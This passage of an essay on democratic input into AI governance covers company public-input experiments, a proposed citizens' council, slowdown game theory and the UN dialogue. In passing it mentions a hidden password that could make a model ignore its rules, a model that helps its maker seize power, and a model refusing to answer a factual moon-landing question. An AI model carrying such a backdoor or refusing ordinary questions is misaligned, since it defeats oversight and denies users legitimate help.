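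The simplest answer to Lafont's objection is that most of the assemblies in this section only advised. Elected politicians still made the decisions, and voters could punish them for it. Lafont welcomes such uses. She thinks that if an informed panel disagrees with the public, everyone else has a reason to look at the question again, and campaigners can use the panel's arguments to persuade them. Her objection is much more serious for Macron's promise, because if he had kept it literally, 150 people would have written regulations for 67 million without any vote.

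An authority can respect Lafont's objection by committing to answer citizens' recommendations without promising to follow them. The weakness of her approach is that persuading a whole public takes time. Ireland took more than a year to go from its assembly's vote on abortion to a referendum, and an AI company can release several new models in that time.

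## Public input to AI companies

AI companies have to decide how their chatbots should discuss elections, or answer someone who hints at suicide, long before a legislature does. Large AI companies now publish many of these choices, Anthropic in Claude's constitution, OpenAI in its Model Spec, and Google in shorter guidelines for its Gemini app. Under the Model Spec, for example, a chatbot asked to help plan a tobacco company should write the business plan without first asking the user to justify the business. Reasonable people disagree about that, and no law settles it.

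The wording of documents such as Claude's constitution matters because it affects how companies train their models. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale that Anthropic gives it to Claude as guidance when Claude helps produce training data. He said that very few people write such documents, though colleagues comment on them. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

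Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that representative government could in principle contribute to AI constitutions, but that he wouldn't try it today because legislatures are too slow. In an essay that June, he worried that governments' early measures were at least a year behind the technology. He has an obvious interest in this view, but companies have to write some rules before any law exists, so some have asked the public for help.

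### The experiments of 2023

OpenAI began by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to develop ways of gathering public input, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Collective Alignment team aims to make AI more democratic*. Their projects, which included The Recursive Public, ranged from video discussions to crowdsourced audits of AI models. OpenAI told applicants that it did not intend the results to be binding. The teams mostly produced methods rather than decisions, and ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed because of their work.

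Anthropic, working with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, trained a model on the public's answers. Anthropic chose the task itself: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier trials without this filter had been confused. Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley* questions how representative the resulting group was. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, assumed the filter would do little harm, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the roughly four in ten who had not will also have to live with AI.

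The participants' statements became training principles in five steps:

1. People voted on statements in Polis and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers had supplied 21 examples to start with.
2. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275. One that it removed would have kept AI from people with criminal records.
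3. The researchers took the statements with the highest scores for agreement across both of the groups that Polis had found. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution had 95. The lowest score that got in was 0.723, which is what a statement gets if about 85 per cent of each group agrees.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
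5. In training, an AI model looked at pairs of possible answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better. The new model learned to give answers of the preferred kind.

The researchers trained a second model in exactly the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's had more about objectivity and about people with disabilities. The models performed much alike:

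| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in rating points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, in rating points | 0 | 22 |

The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, which means that raters would prefer it about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant, while *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, reports no significant difference.

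The method left out the hardest questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The method excluded both before training because the two groups disagreed about them, yet a public decision is most useful where people disagree. The researchers also didn't ask what the model should do when two chosen principles conflict, which left that to the model.

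Both models were small and made for research, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from this work. Amodei told Patel that the company had incorporated "some of those changes", without saying which. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning to Claude. Amodei said that public input would be harder to add to this version, because the whole document has to be coherent.

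### OpenAI's later rounds

By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August it published results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

OpenAI again chose the questions. Each participant saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. Instead, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that the public largely agrees with the Spec. The evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences,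 so it might have agreed with people fairly often without the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, reproduces the results. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Many participants also wanted the chatbot to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it already intended to allow this but needed to do more work on safeguards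 first.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for caution, because someone who ranks four answers to a single request has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. But the company could have explained that danger to the participants and asked them again. It did not check its final proposals with them either. The only known change it made was to clarify an existing rule, and OpenAI says it is less likely to accept public proposals about the rules with the most authority.

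A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), turned the earlier participants' comments into about 15,000 written criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how he can legally avoid hiring them. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted it to stay neutral and not scold him. The full dataset keeps such conflicting criteria, but a shorter version keeps at most four compatible ones for each request, which Hitzig and colleagues admit often favours the dominant view.

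They then asked 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The criteria help explain why people disagree, but OpenAI hasn't announced any product changes based on them. In March 2026 the company said that various kinds of public feedback had led to many changes in the Spec, but it didn't say which came from these rounds.

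All of these exercises, like Meta's deliberative polls, were about how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build or release a more powerful one. Carlsmith also points out that Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's main production models, so it may not apply to models the company uses only internally.

### What a voluntary promise is worth

A company that asks for the public's advice can ignore it or stop asking. Facebook once went further and promised to follow its users' votes on some policies if at least 30 per cent of users took part. In November 2012 it proposed ending these votes, and users voted on the proposal in December. About 88 per cent of voters objected, but only some 670,000 of roughly a billion users had taken part, so Facebook ended the votes. The company had set the threshold itself and had done little to help users reach it.

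Rose, who worked on Meta's polls, writes that many early efforts to involve the public in AI were seen as "nice to have" and were easy to keep separate from the main decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes AI engineers for preferring efficient ways of adding up the beliefs people already have. This criticism fits the Anthropic and OpenAI studies, in which participants voted or ranked answers without any real discussion.

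Staff who run such programmes may also lose faith in their employer. Zoë Hitzig, the first author of the CoVal study, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 after it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she did not object to advertising as such. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she worried about manipulation, because users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships. It also reports that she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises. Her resignation doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise about public input. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but OpenAI can rewrite the Spec. American regulators can act against a company that deceives consumers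 by breaking a specific promise, but the company can often avoid this by changing the promise first.

Public input to an AI company can take effect faster than a law and address more specific questions. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects within about three months, so a good suggestion could reach users quickly. Congress is unlikely to debate whether a chatbot may write a speech against a named politician, and a law about this might violate the right to free speech. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats Anthropic's experiment and Meta's forums as promising first steps towards more democratic control.

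Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, thinks elected governments express the democratic will much better than a focus group. He adds that American democracy alone would not be enough, since the models affect people all over the world. Users can switch to a company whose rules they prefer, but he counts only three or four leading developers. The companies also move quickly partly because nobody outside can appeal their decisions.

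Even a company that accepted every suggestion would find it hard to prove that it had. Much of a model's behaviour depends on training data and methods that the company keeps secret. Carlsmith warns that readers could not tell from the published text whether a hidden password would make a model ignore its rules. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### A citizens' council for AI constitutions

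The legal scholar Kevin Frazier asks in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026) what could give any public process the right to bind a private company. He had already suggested an answer in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), which is that the federal government can set conditions as a large customer. He proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose the constitutions that AI models must follow to qualify for federal contracts.

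Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would probably prepare much of the briefing. AI companies, a few research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 electronic signatures could submit constitutions. CAISI would analyse them for gaps and risks, and the Council would select three, which would normally stay in place for two years. If AI advanced so much that one became inadequate, CAISI could call the members back and suggest amendments. The next Council could keep, amend or replace all three.

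No company would have to take part. Federal contracts are lucrative, so Frazier expects few to refuse, and he thinks large firms and charities would start to prefer models that meet the same standard. He may be too confident, since Anthropic has already risked losing federal work to keep its own rules, in its quarrel with the government over military uses. Frazier's plan would also let companies sell one model to the government and a different one to everybody else.

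Members would choose from three constitutions that others had written. If Anthropic's were one of them, Anthropic would have nothing to change. The public would struggle to add one, because 100,000 signatures would be hard to collect for a long technical document. CAISI is also supposed to assess how models perform under each constitution, so somebody would have to train those models. Anthropic's researchers doubted that they could have trained theirs without close help from the method's inventors, and one of their early models answered "hey" by apologising for its previous responses.

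The voting rule also matters, and Frazier doesn't specify one. If each member could vote for three constitutions, 51 of the 100 members could choose all three by voting the same way. A proportional rule would let a large minority choose one of the three, so companies would have a real choice.

CAISI would have great influence over the Council, since it would help brief members, vet submissions and decide when to call for amendments. It is part of the Commerce Department, so a president could pressure it. Frazier would have experts from government and industry prepare the training materials, and critics of both should help prepare them too. The US Constitution also requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint people who exercise significant federal authority. The Council might therefore be limited to advising an official, who could reject its choice.

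Rose supports the idea as a way to move from public input to public oversight. It would give citizens more power than any company has offered them, although a later government could withdraw the purchasing rule unless Congress had made it law. Amodei described a simpler option to Patel, a law requiring every AI constitution to begin with the same section, which would override everything after it. He rejected this as too rigid. But a short section could cover a few matters of wide concern, such as whether a model may help its maker seize power, and let companies write the rest.

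A single federal agency could try Frazier's idea on a smaller scale. An agency buying a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could ask a panel chosen by lot to settle a few disputed rules, such as when the chatbot must pass someone to a human official. The supplier could probably follow many of these rules without training a new model, and the agency could test whether the chatbot follows them before paying.

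## Decisions that cross borders

Some decisions about AI work only if several countries make them together. If the United States slowed its own companies, Chinese companies could carry on, and people in Kenya or Brazil would have to live with the results either way. Governments can agree on limits, which takes negotiators, inspectors and enough support at home. People from many countries can also deliberate about what they want from AI, which takes a fair lottery, interpreters and an authority willing to listen. These are separate tasks, because governments can make a binding agreement that no ordinary citizen has discussed, and they can ignore even wise conclusions from a world assembly.

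### Deals that must also pass at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam argued that a leader negotiating an international agreement plays a "two-level game", in which she bargains with foreign governments but also needs the support of her own legislature, parties and interest groups. Putnam called the range of deals that would pass at home her "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

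Suppose two countries are negotiating how long to delay their next AI models. One country's senate would accept up to six months. The other's leaders want at least three, because a shorter delay wouldn't be worth letting inspectors in. They can agree on anything from three to six months. If the senate lowers its limit to four months, a deal is still possible, and its negotiator may get better terms because she can truthfully say the senate won't accept a longer delay. If the senate lowers its limit to two months, there is no deal, even if the leaders of both countries want one.

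Domestic publics have both helped and blocked international agreements. In the early 1960s many American parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and in 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere but underground. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would limit emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones such as China. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but never asked the Senate to approve it. Putnam called this kind of failure involuntary defection, because the leader would keep the promise if they could.

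An AI treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, which almost certainly means votes from both parties. A president can also make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon it.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These results suggest that Americans might support an international deal to slow AI, but someone who wants a slowdown may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. An organiser who wants to know what would pass at home has to ask people about the terms of a deal.

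Public support also achieves little when a leader doesn't want to negotiate. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). China's foreign ministry also objected, warning against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei had asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so it isn't surprising that his plan wasn't a deal China could accept.

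### How much trust a slowdown needs

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but will settle for a hare if he expects the others to leave.

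For two countries, the payoffs to one of them might look like this:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4 × p on average, while racing is always worth 3. Holding back is the better choice only if p is greater than 0.75. A government that is 70 per cent sure its rival will hold back does better on average by racing, even though both would be better off if both held back.

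The 75 per cent threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating rival early enough for the country that held back to start racing again, so that holding back alone is worth 2 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4 × p + 2 × (1 − p), which exceeds the 3 from racing once p is above 50 per cent. Inspections can therefore make cooperation rational even if they don't make the rival more honest. Evidence that racing is dangerous has a similar effect. If racing is worth only 1, and holding back alone is still worth 0, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

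More participants make the problem harder. With five leading developers, each has to trust the other four. If each of those four is 90 per cent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is only about 66 per cent, which is below the original threshold.

If a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now better whether the rival holds back (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). Both countries therefore race and get 3 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Penalties can help, and so can repeated dealings, in which each side can punish the other's cheating next time. But repetition doesn't help if the first winner gains a permanent advantage.

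Which game fits AI depends mainly on what a government expects to gain by winning. Trump's remark suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4, and winning alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. The average value of winning alone falls below 4 once the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 30 per cent is in a stag hunt. If the two negotiate, the second has good reason not to trust the first.

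So Landemore and Tang may be right about the real danger but wrong about how governments will behave, because governments act on what they believe. World Journal's Chinese-language editorial *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* calls the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedies it recommends (tacit understandings, hotlines and a minimum of trust) better suit a stag hunt. It doubts that a written agreement to slow down will come soon. Narrower deals are easier because neither side gives up much. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

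### The first UN dialogue on AI

The United Nations gives governments a place to talk but no way to check what their rivals are doing. Its General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* promises every country "a seat at the table", whereas most earlier talks took place in smaller groups such as the G7.

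The preparations reached well beyond the usual rich countries. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, and six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions (IT-Online, 2026). More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups.

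CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that the meeting had more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the rules barred people acting only in a personal capacity, so no one could attend simply as a citizen.

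The main product was an 18-page summary, which the two chairs published on 8 September. It identifies themes on which many countries agreed, such as protecting children and helping poorer countries use AI. It is the chairs' account of the discussion, so no government has promised to act on it. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. The basic difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including everyone makes the forum legitimate but makes substantial agreement harder.

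The national statements differed widely. EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights, while the statement from China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, never mentioned human rights. The statements also contained very little about where governments might address AI threats to peace and security. Wider access to the technology looked like the most promising subject for real commitments.

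Shortly before the meeting, *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposed judging the meeting by whether it produced a short list of workstreams, people named to lead them, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. These are good tests because someone can check whether they were met. The first session set a date and some broad themes, but left most of the rest to whoever designs the second.

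Equal seats also don't give countries equal power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at about 5. The other countries, which make up most of the UN, share the rest. In September 2025 the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The Dialogue can help other countries agree on what to ask of Washington and Beijing, but can't make either slow down.

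### Governments that voters cannot remove

Many of the governments with equal seats don't hold free elections. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, where elections are still competitive, but China would count as an autocracy even under a much narrower definition. When a Chinese diplomat accepts a limit on AI, she commits her government, but this doesn't show that Chinese citizens agree.

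An agreement on the pace of AI should include China even if Chinese citizens have no vote on it, because without China it would fail at its main purpose. The Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban, and its citizens breathed cleaner air although none of them had voted for it. It is better to judge such an agreement by whether the parties comply, and not to claim that it expresses the will of the people in every country that signs.

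Leaders who don't face voters still need support at home, including from the army, the ruling party and large companies. World Journal suggests that China's Communist Party has reason to fear AI, which could upset the economy and weaken the party's control. Such leaders can also make public opinion look stronger or weaker than it is. Jessica Chen Weiss showed in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that China's government allowed anti-American protests in 1999, when it wanted to look resolute, and prevented them in 2001, when it wanted to calm a dispute. Foreign negotiators should be cautious about believing an autocrat who says that his people would never accept a deal.

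Deliberation is sometimes possible in autocracies. In 2005 James Fishkin helped run a deliberative poll in Zeguo, a Chinese township, where residents chosen by lot ranked proposed public works and local officials largely followed their ranking. But local projects such as sewage plants are safer to discuss than national AI policy. If people from an autocracy join an international assembly, the organisers should recruit them without going through the state, let them vote secretly and publish no names without permission. Even then, some will censor themselves, and the organisers should acknowledge this in the assembly's report.

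### Can a world public govern itself?

The democratic theorist Robert Dahl doubted that international bodies could ever be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he noted that citizens have trouble controlling foreign policy even in well-established democracies, because most people know little about it and leaders can usually act first and explain later. Controlling an international body would be harder still. People in every country would need parties that compete across borders, news media that cover the arguments, and chances to participate roughly as good as those they have at home. They would also need enough in common for the losers to accept sacrifices for strangers. Dahl thought all this very unlikely. He didn't want to abolish international organisations, but he wanted people to call them bargaining systems among officials and to count the loss of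 democracy against them.

Andrew Moravcsik (2004) replied that critics hold international bodies to a standard that no country meets. National democracies also leave important decisions to judges and central bankers, and elected governments can supervise the officials they send abroad. David Held argued in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995) that markets, pollution and technology already cross borders, so voters don't keep control by refusing to build international institutions.

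Held's argument is strong for frontier AI. A Kenyan has no control over an American model now, so she would lose none if an international body restrained it. Moravcsik's argument is weaker here, since a parliament can supervise its own diplomats but not the two governments that matter most. Neither really answers Dahl on binding decisions. Even if everyone affected deserves a say, nobody yet knows how eight billion people could remove a world authority that did badly.

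A body that only gives advice is easier to defend, because it doesn't need the parties and elections that Dahl found missing. European experience suggests that such a body is practical across borders. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* counts ten European Citizens' Panels, with about 2,000 people chosen at random from across the EU. But the EU also has an elected parliament that can take up a panel's ideas, and the world has no comparable parliament. The Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes research on AI and democracy more generally for concentrating on temporary assemblies and neglecting the lasting publics on which democracy depends. This criticism would apply especially to a world assembly, because its members would go home to countries that share hardly any newspapers or parties.

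### The Global Assembly of 2021

The 2021 Global Assembly, the first serious attempt at a citizens' assembly for the whole world, dealt with climate change. It had 100 members, each representing nearly 80 million people. To select them, a computer first picked 100 points on the map at random, giving densely populated areas a greater chance. Community organisations near each point then found people who might take part, and a second lottery chose the members from this group so that the assembly would resemble the world's population.

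This design avoided some of the problems of inviting people by post. Many countries have no reliable list of addresses, and a local group can reach people who can't read or have never used a computer. But each group's contacts affected who heard about the assembly, so the first stage of recruitment wasn't random within each place.

The members met online for about 68 hours, with interpreters, to discuss how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. They asked for a human right to a clean environment and for international law to treat severe destruction of nature as a crime. They published an interim statement on 30 October 2021, only a day before the UN climate conference in Glasgow opened, and the final declaration on 18 December, five weeks after it had closed. Governments had no duty to reply, and there is little sign that the assembly changed what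 they negotiated.

It did show that a lottery could bring farmers and office workers from very different countries into one discussion. The organisers then planned a permanent assembly. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped it would take up AI after starting with climate. Wilson co-founded the Iswe Foundation, which helped create the original assembly, so he is not a neutral judge of the permanent one's promise.

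### Connecting citizens to the UN

A world assembly on AI would need somewhere to send its conclusions. In 2024 Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five designs after interviews and workshops with people in the field. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes several of them in more detail. Each has an obvious difficulty:

| Design | What citizens would do | Difficulty |
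|---|---|---|
| Review of summits and reports | Respond to what governments and scientists have concluded | Others have already set the agenda |
| Independent global assembly | Agree on reports meant to influence policy and public debate | No authority has to answer |
| Distributed dialogues | Meet locally in a common format, with one report combining the results | People from different countries may never meet |
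| Collective intelligence | Take part in large online discussions | Misses people who are offline |
| Commissioning body | Consider AI within an existing assembly, such as one on climate | AI gets only part of the members' attention |

In 2026 Davies and several organisations combined some of these designs in a proposal for a citizens' track, which they launched in Geneva on the day the UN Dialogue opened. Communities would hold their own assemblies on AI, and international bodies would create "docking points", set stages in their work when they must hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks officials to commit to these docking points and funders to pay for local assemblies and the links between them.

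The proposal addresses the right problem, since the 2021 assembly had no such place to deliver its conclusions. But a docking point will be worth little if it only means a ten-minute speech at a side event. The UN could agree to publish a written answer to the main recommendations before its next session and tell local organisers a year ahead which questions it will discuss. If communities all answer different questions, their answers will be hard to combine into one report, and whoever writes that report will have a great deal of influence over what it says.

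So far the citizens' track is a campaign, not part of the UN. Citizens' Track on AI lists workshops in September 2026 where supporters began designing a toolkit for community assemblies, along with recommendations for the next Dialogue. The May 2027 session and an AI summit in Geneva the same year are the obvious occasions for a trial.

### What the large numbers count

University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a new collection of more than 80 public processes on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. This is useful evidence that people will take part, but such a total can count someone who clicked on a website for five minutes the same as someone who studied AI for four days.

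The same problem appears in the largest international exercises, most of which companies ran:

| Exercise | People | Countries | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 | 159 | Each talked to an AI about their uses and hopes |
| Meta's forum on virtual worlds, 2022 | More than 6,300 | 32 | Discussed bullying in small online groups |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 | 4 | Deliberated, with each country separate |
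| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 | Ranked a chatbot's answers |

Of the four exercises, Anthropic's reached by far the most people, in 70 languages and a single week, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. But the participants were all users of Anthropic's product, and they never heard from one another. None of the four exercises asked people from rival countries to decide together how fast frontier AI should develop.

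### An assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore and Tang proposed in September 2026 to put that question to a global citizens' assembly. They argue that a slowdown needs a way to verify that everyone is keeping to it and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see their systems as employees do. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators whom the companies engage, using limits the companies set, can't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. They therefore want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

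They are right about the evaluators, but it is less clear that citizens would be better witnesses. Members of an assembly can't tell whether a laboratory is secretly training a model. They would have to rely on inspectors, and a government that distrusts the inspectors has no reason to trust 100 laypeople who repeat their findings. If seats were allotted by population, about 17 of the 100 would come from China and four from the United States. The American government might suspect that China had put pressure on the 17, and the Chinese government might suspect that American companies had won over the others. Rivals have also checked each other's compliance without a neutral witness. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites.

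An assembly could contribute more to deciding what inspectors should look for, since how much danger justifies a slowdown is a question of values. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies are also suited to reviewing whether institutions acted within publicly accepted limits. A global assembly might do this for an agreement on the pace of AI development, if governments had already made one.

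The assembly could also affect politics at home. If ordinary Americans and Chinese, after hearing the same evidence, both preferred a mutual slowdown, it would be harder for either government to say that its public would never accept one. This would work only if many people heard about the result and believed it, and few people heard of the Global Assembly in 2021.

A month earlier, Landemore had described how a process on this scale might develop. AI systems with hundreds of millions of users would first ask people what they want AI to do and never do, and draft a statement within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly. She thinks the UN is the natural convener for it. Later stages could overrule earlier ones, but the early draft would give the world at least a rough statement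 if time ran out.

She acknowledges weaknesses in the first stage. She cites an Economist comparison of 25 AI models with survey answers from 88 countries, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. Having several models check one another might help, but the same few companies would still control them. A chatbot also can't consult people who are offline, and there were still about 2.2 billion of them in 2025.

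Landemore expects the final document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though no court can enforce most of it. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to shared safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power. That might persuade a medium-sized country, but it is hardly a threat to the United States, which already has most of the computing power.

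### Starting at home

These weaknesses are a good reason to work locally or nationally instead. Port Washington's voters changed their city's law in one evening, while the Global Assembly's members worked for weeks without changing any law. American voters also have much more power over frontier AI than a world assembly would, because most of the leading companies and computers are under American law. An organiser in Ohio with one year and a small budget will probably achieve more there than in Geneva.

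Amodei's argument leaves room for national action. He thinks companies in democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects overtake them. If he is right, Congress could impose a slowdown within that lead without asking anyone abroad, but a longer one would need an international agreement. Local action also gives no voice to people outside the few countries that develop frontier models. For them, a coalition of governments or a citizens' track at the UN may be the only way to be heard, even if a weak one.

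Local votes can also support an international deal. In 1982 voters in nine American states approved measures calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals together. The measures were not binding, and President Reagan opposed a freeze. Historians still disagree about how much the movement contributed to the arms treaties that followed, since the change of leadership in Moscow also mattered a great deal. But under the proposal the United States would freeze its arsenal only if the Soviet Union did too, so a voter could support it without wanting her country to disarm alone.

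A state could copy that wording in a ballot measure on AI, asking voters whether their senators should support a limit on frontier training that takes effect only when inspectors confirm that China has accepted the same limit. The senators would learn more from the answer than from another poll on whether AI is moving too fast.

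## Deciding in time and revising decisions

A citizens' assembly usually takes longer than an AI company takes to replace its best model. The assembly's recommendations can therefore arrive after the decision they should have influenced, or deal with systems that few people still use.

### Two calendars

East Belgium, the German-speaking region where mini-publics are a regular part of parliament's work, held one on integrating migrants. Mehr Demokratie's *You can never do enough for integration* gives the main dates. The last column shows when each stage would come if the same process had started in April 2026:

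| Stage | Actual date | If it had started in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Call for topics | May 2022 | April 2026 |
| Choice of topic | 21 January 2023 | December 2026 |
| Parliament's reply to the recommendations | 8 November 2023 | October 2027 |
| Draft report on what the government has done | 12 February 2025 | January 2029 |

OpenAI would have replaced its leading model three times before this assembly had a topic. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April (Jordamøn, 2026, *The AI Landscape*), GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, on 17 November (TecAdmin, 2026, *November 2026 AI Models*). Anthropic released major models in April, June, September and November.

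Citizens can work much faster than they did in East Belgium, which was not in a hurry. Its first assembly presented its recommendations in early October 2020 and had an official reply by mid-December, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. Taiwan passed its law on fraudulent advertisements four months after a one-day deliberation. The quickest example on AI is a lay panel that met during the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Davies (2023) reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* that the panel heard experts, deliberated and published recommendations within a week. But its first recommendation was to create a global governing body for AI, which still doesn't exist.

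How often new models appear matters less than how soon a decision becomes hard to reverse:

| Decision | What makes it hard to reverse | Can it wait for an assembly? |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk from AI a country will accept | Very little, since a legislature can change the standard | Yes |
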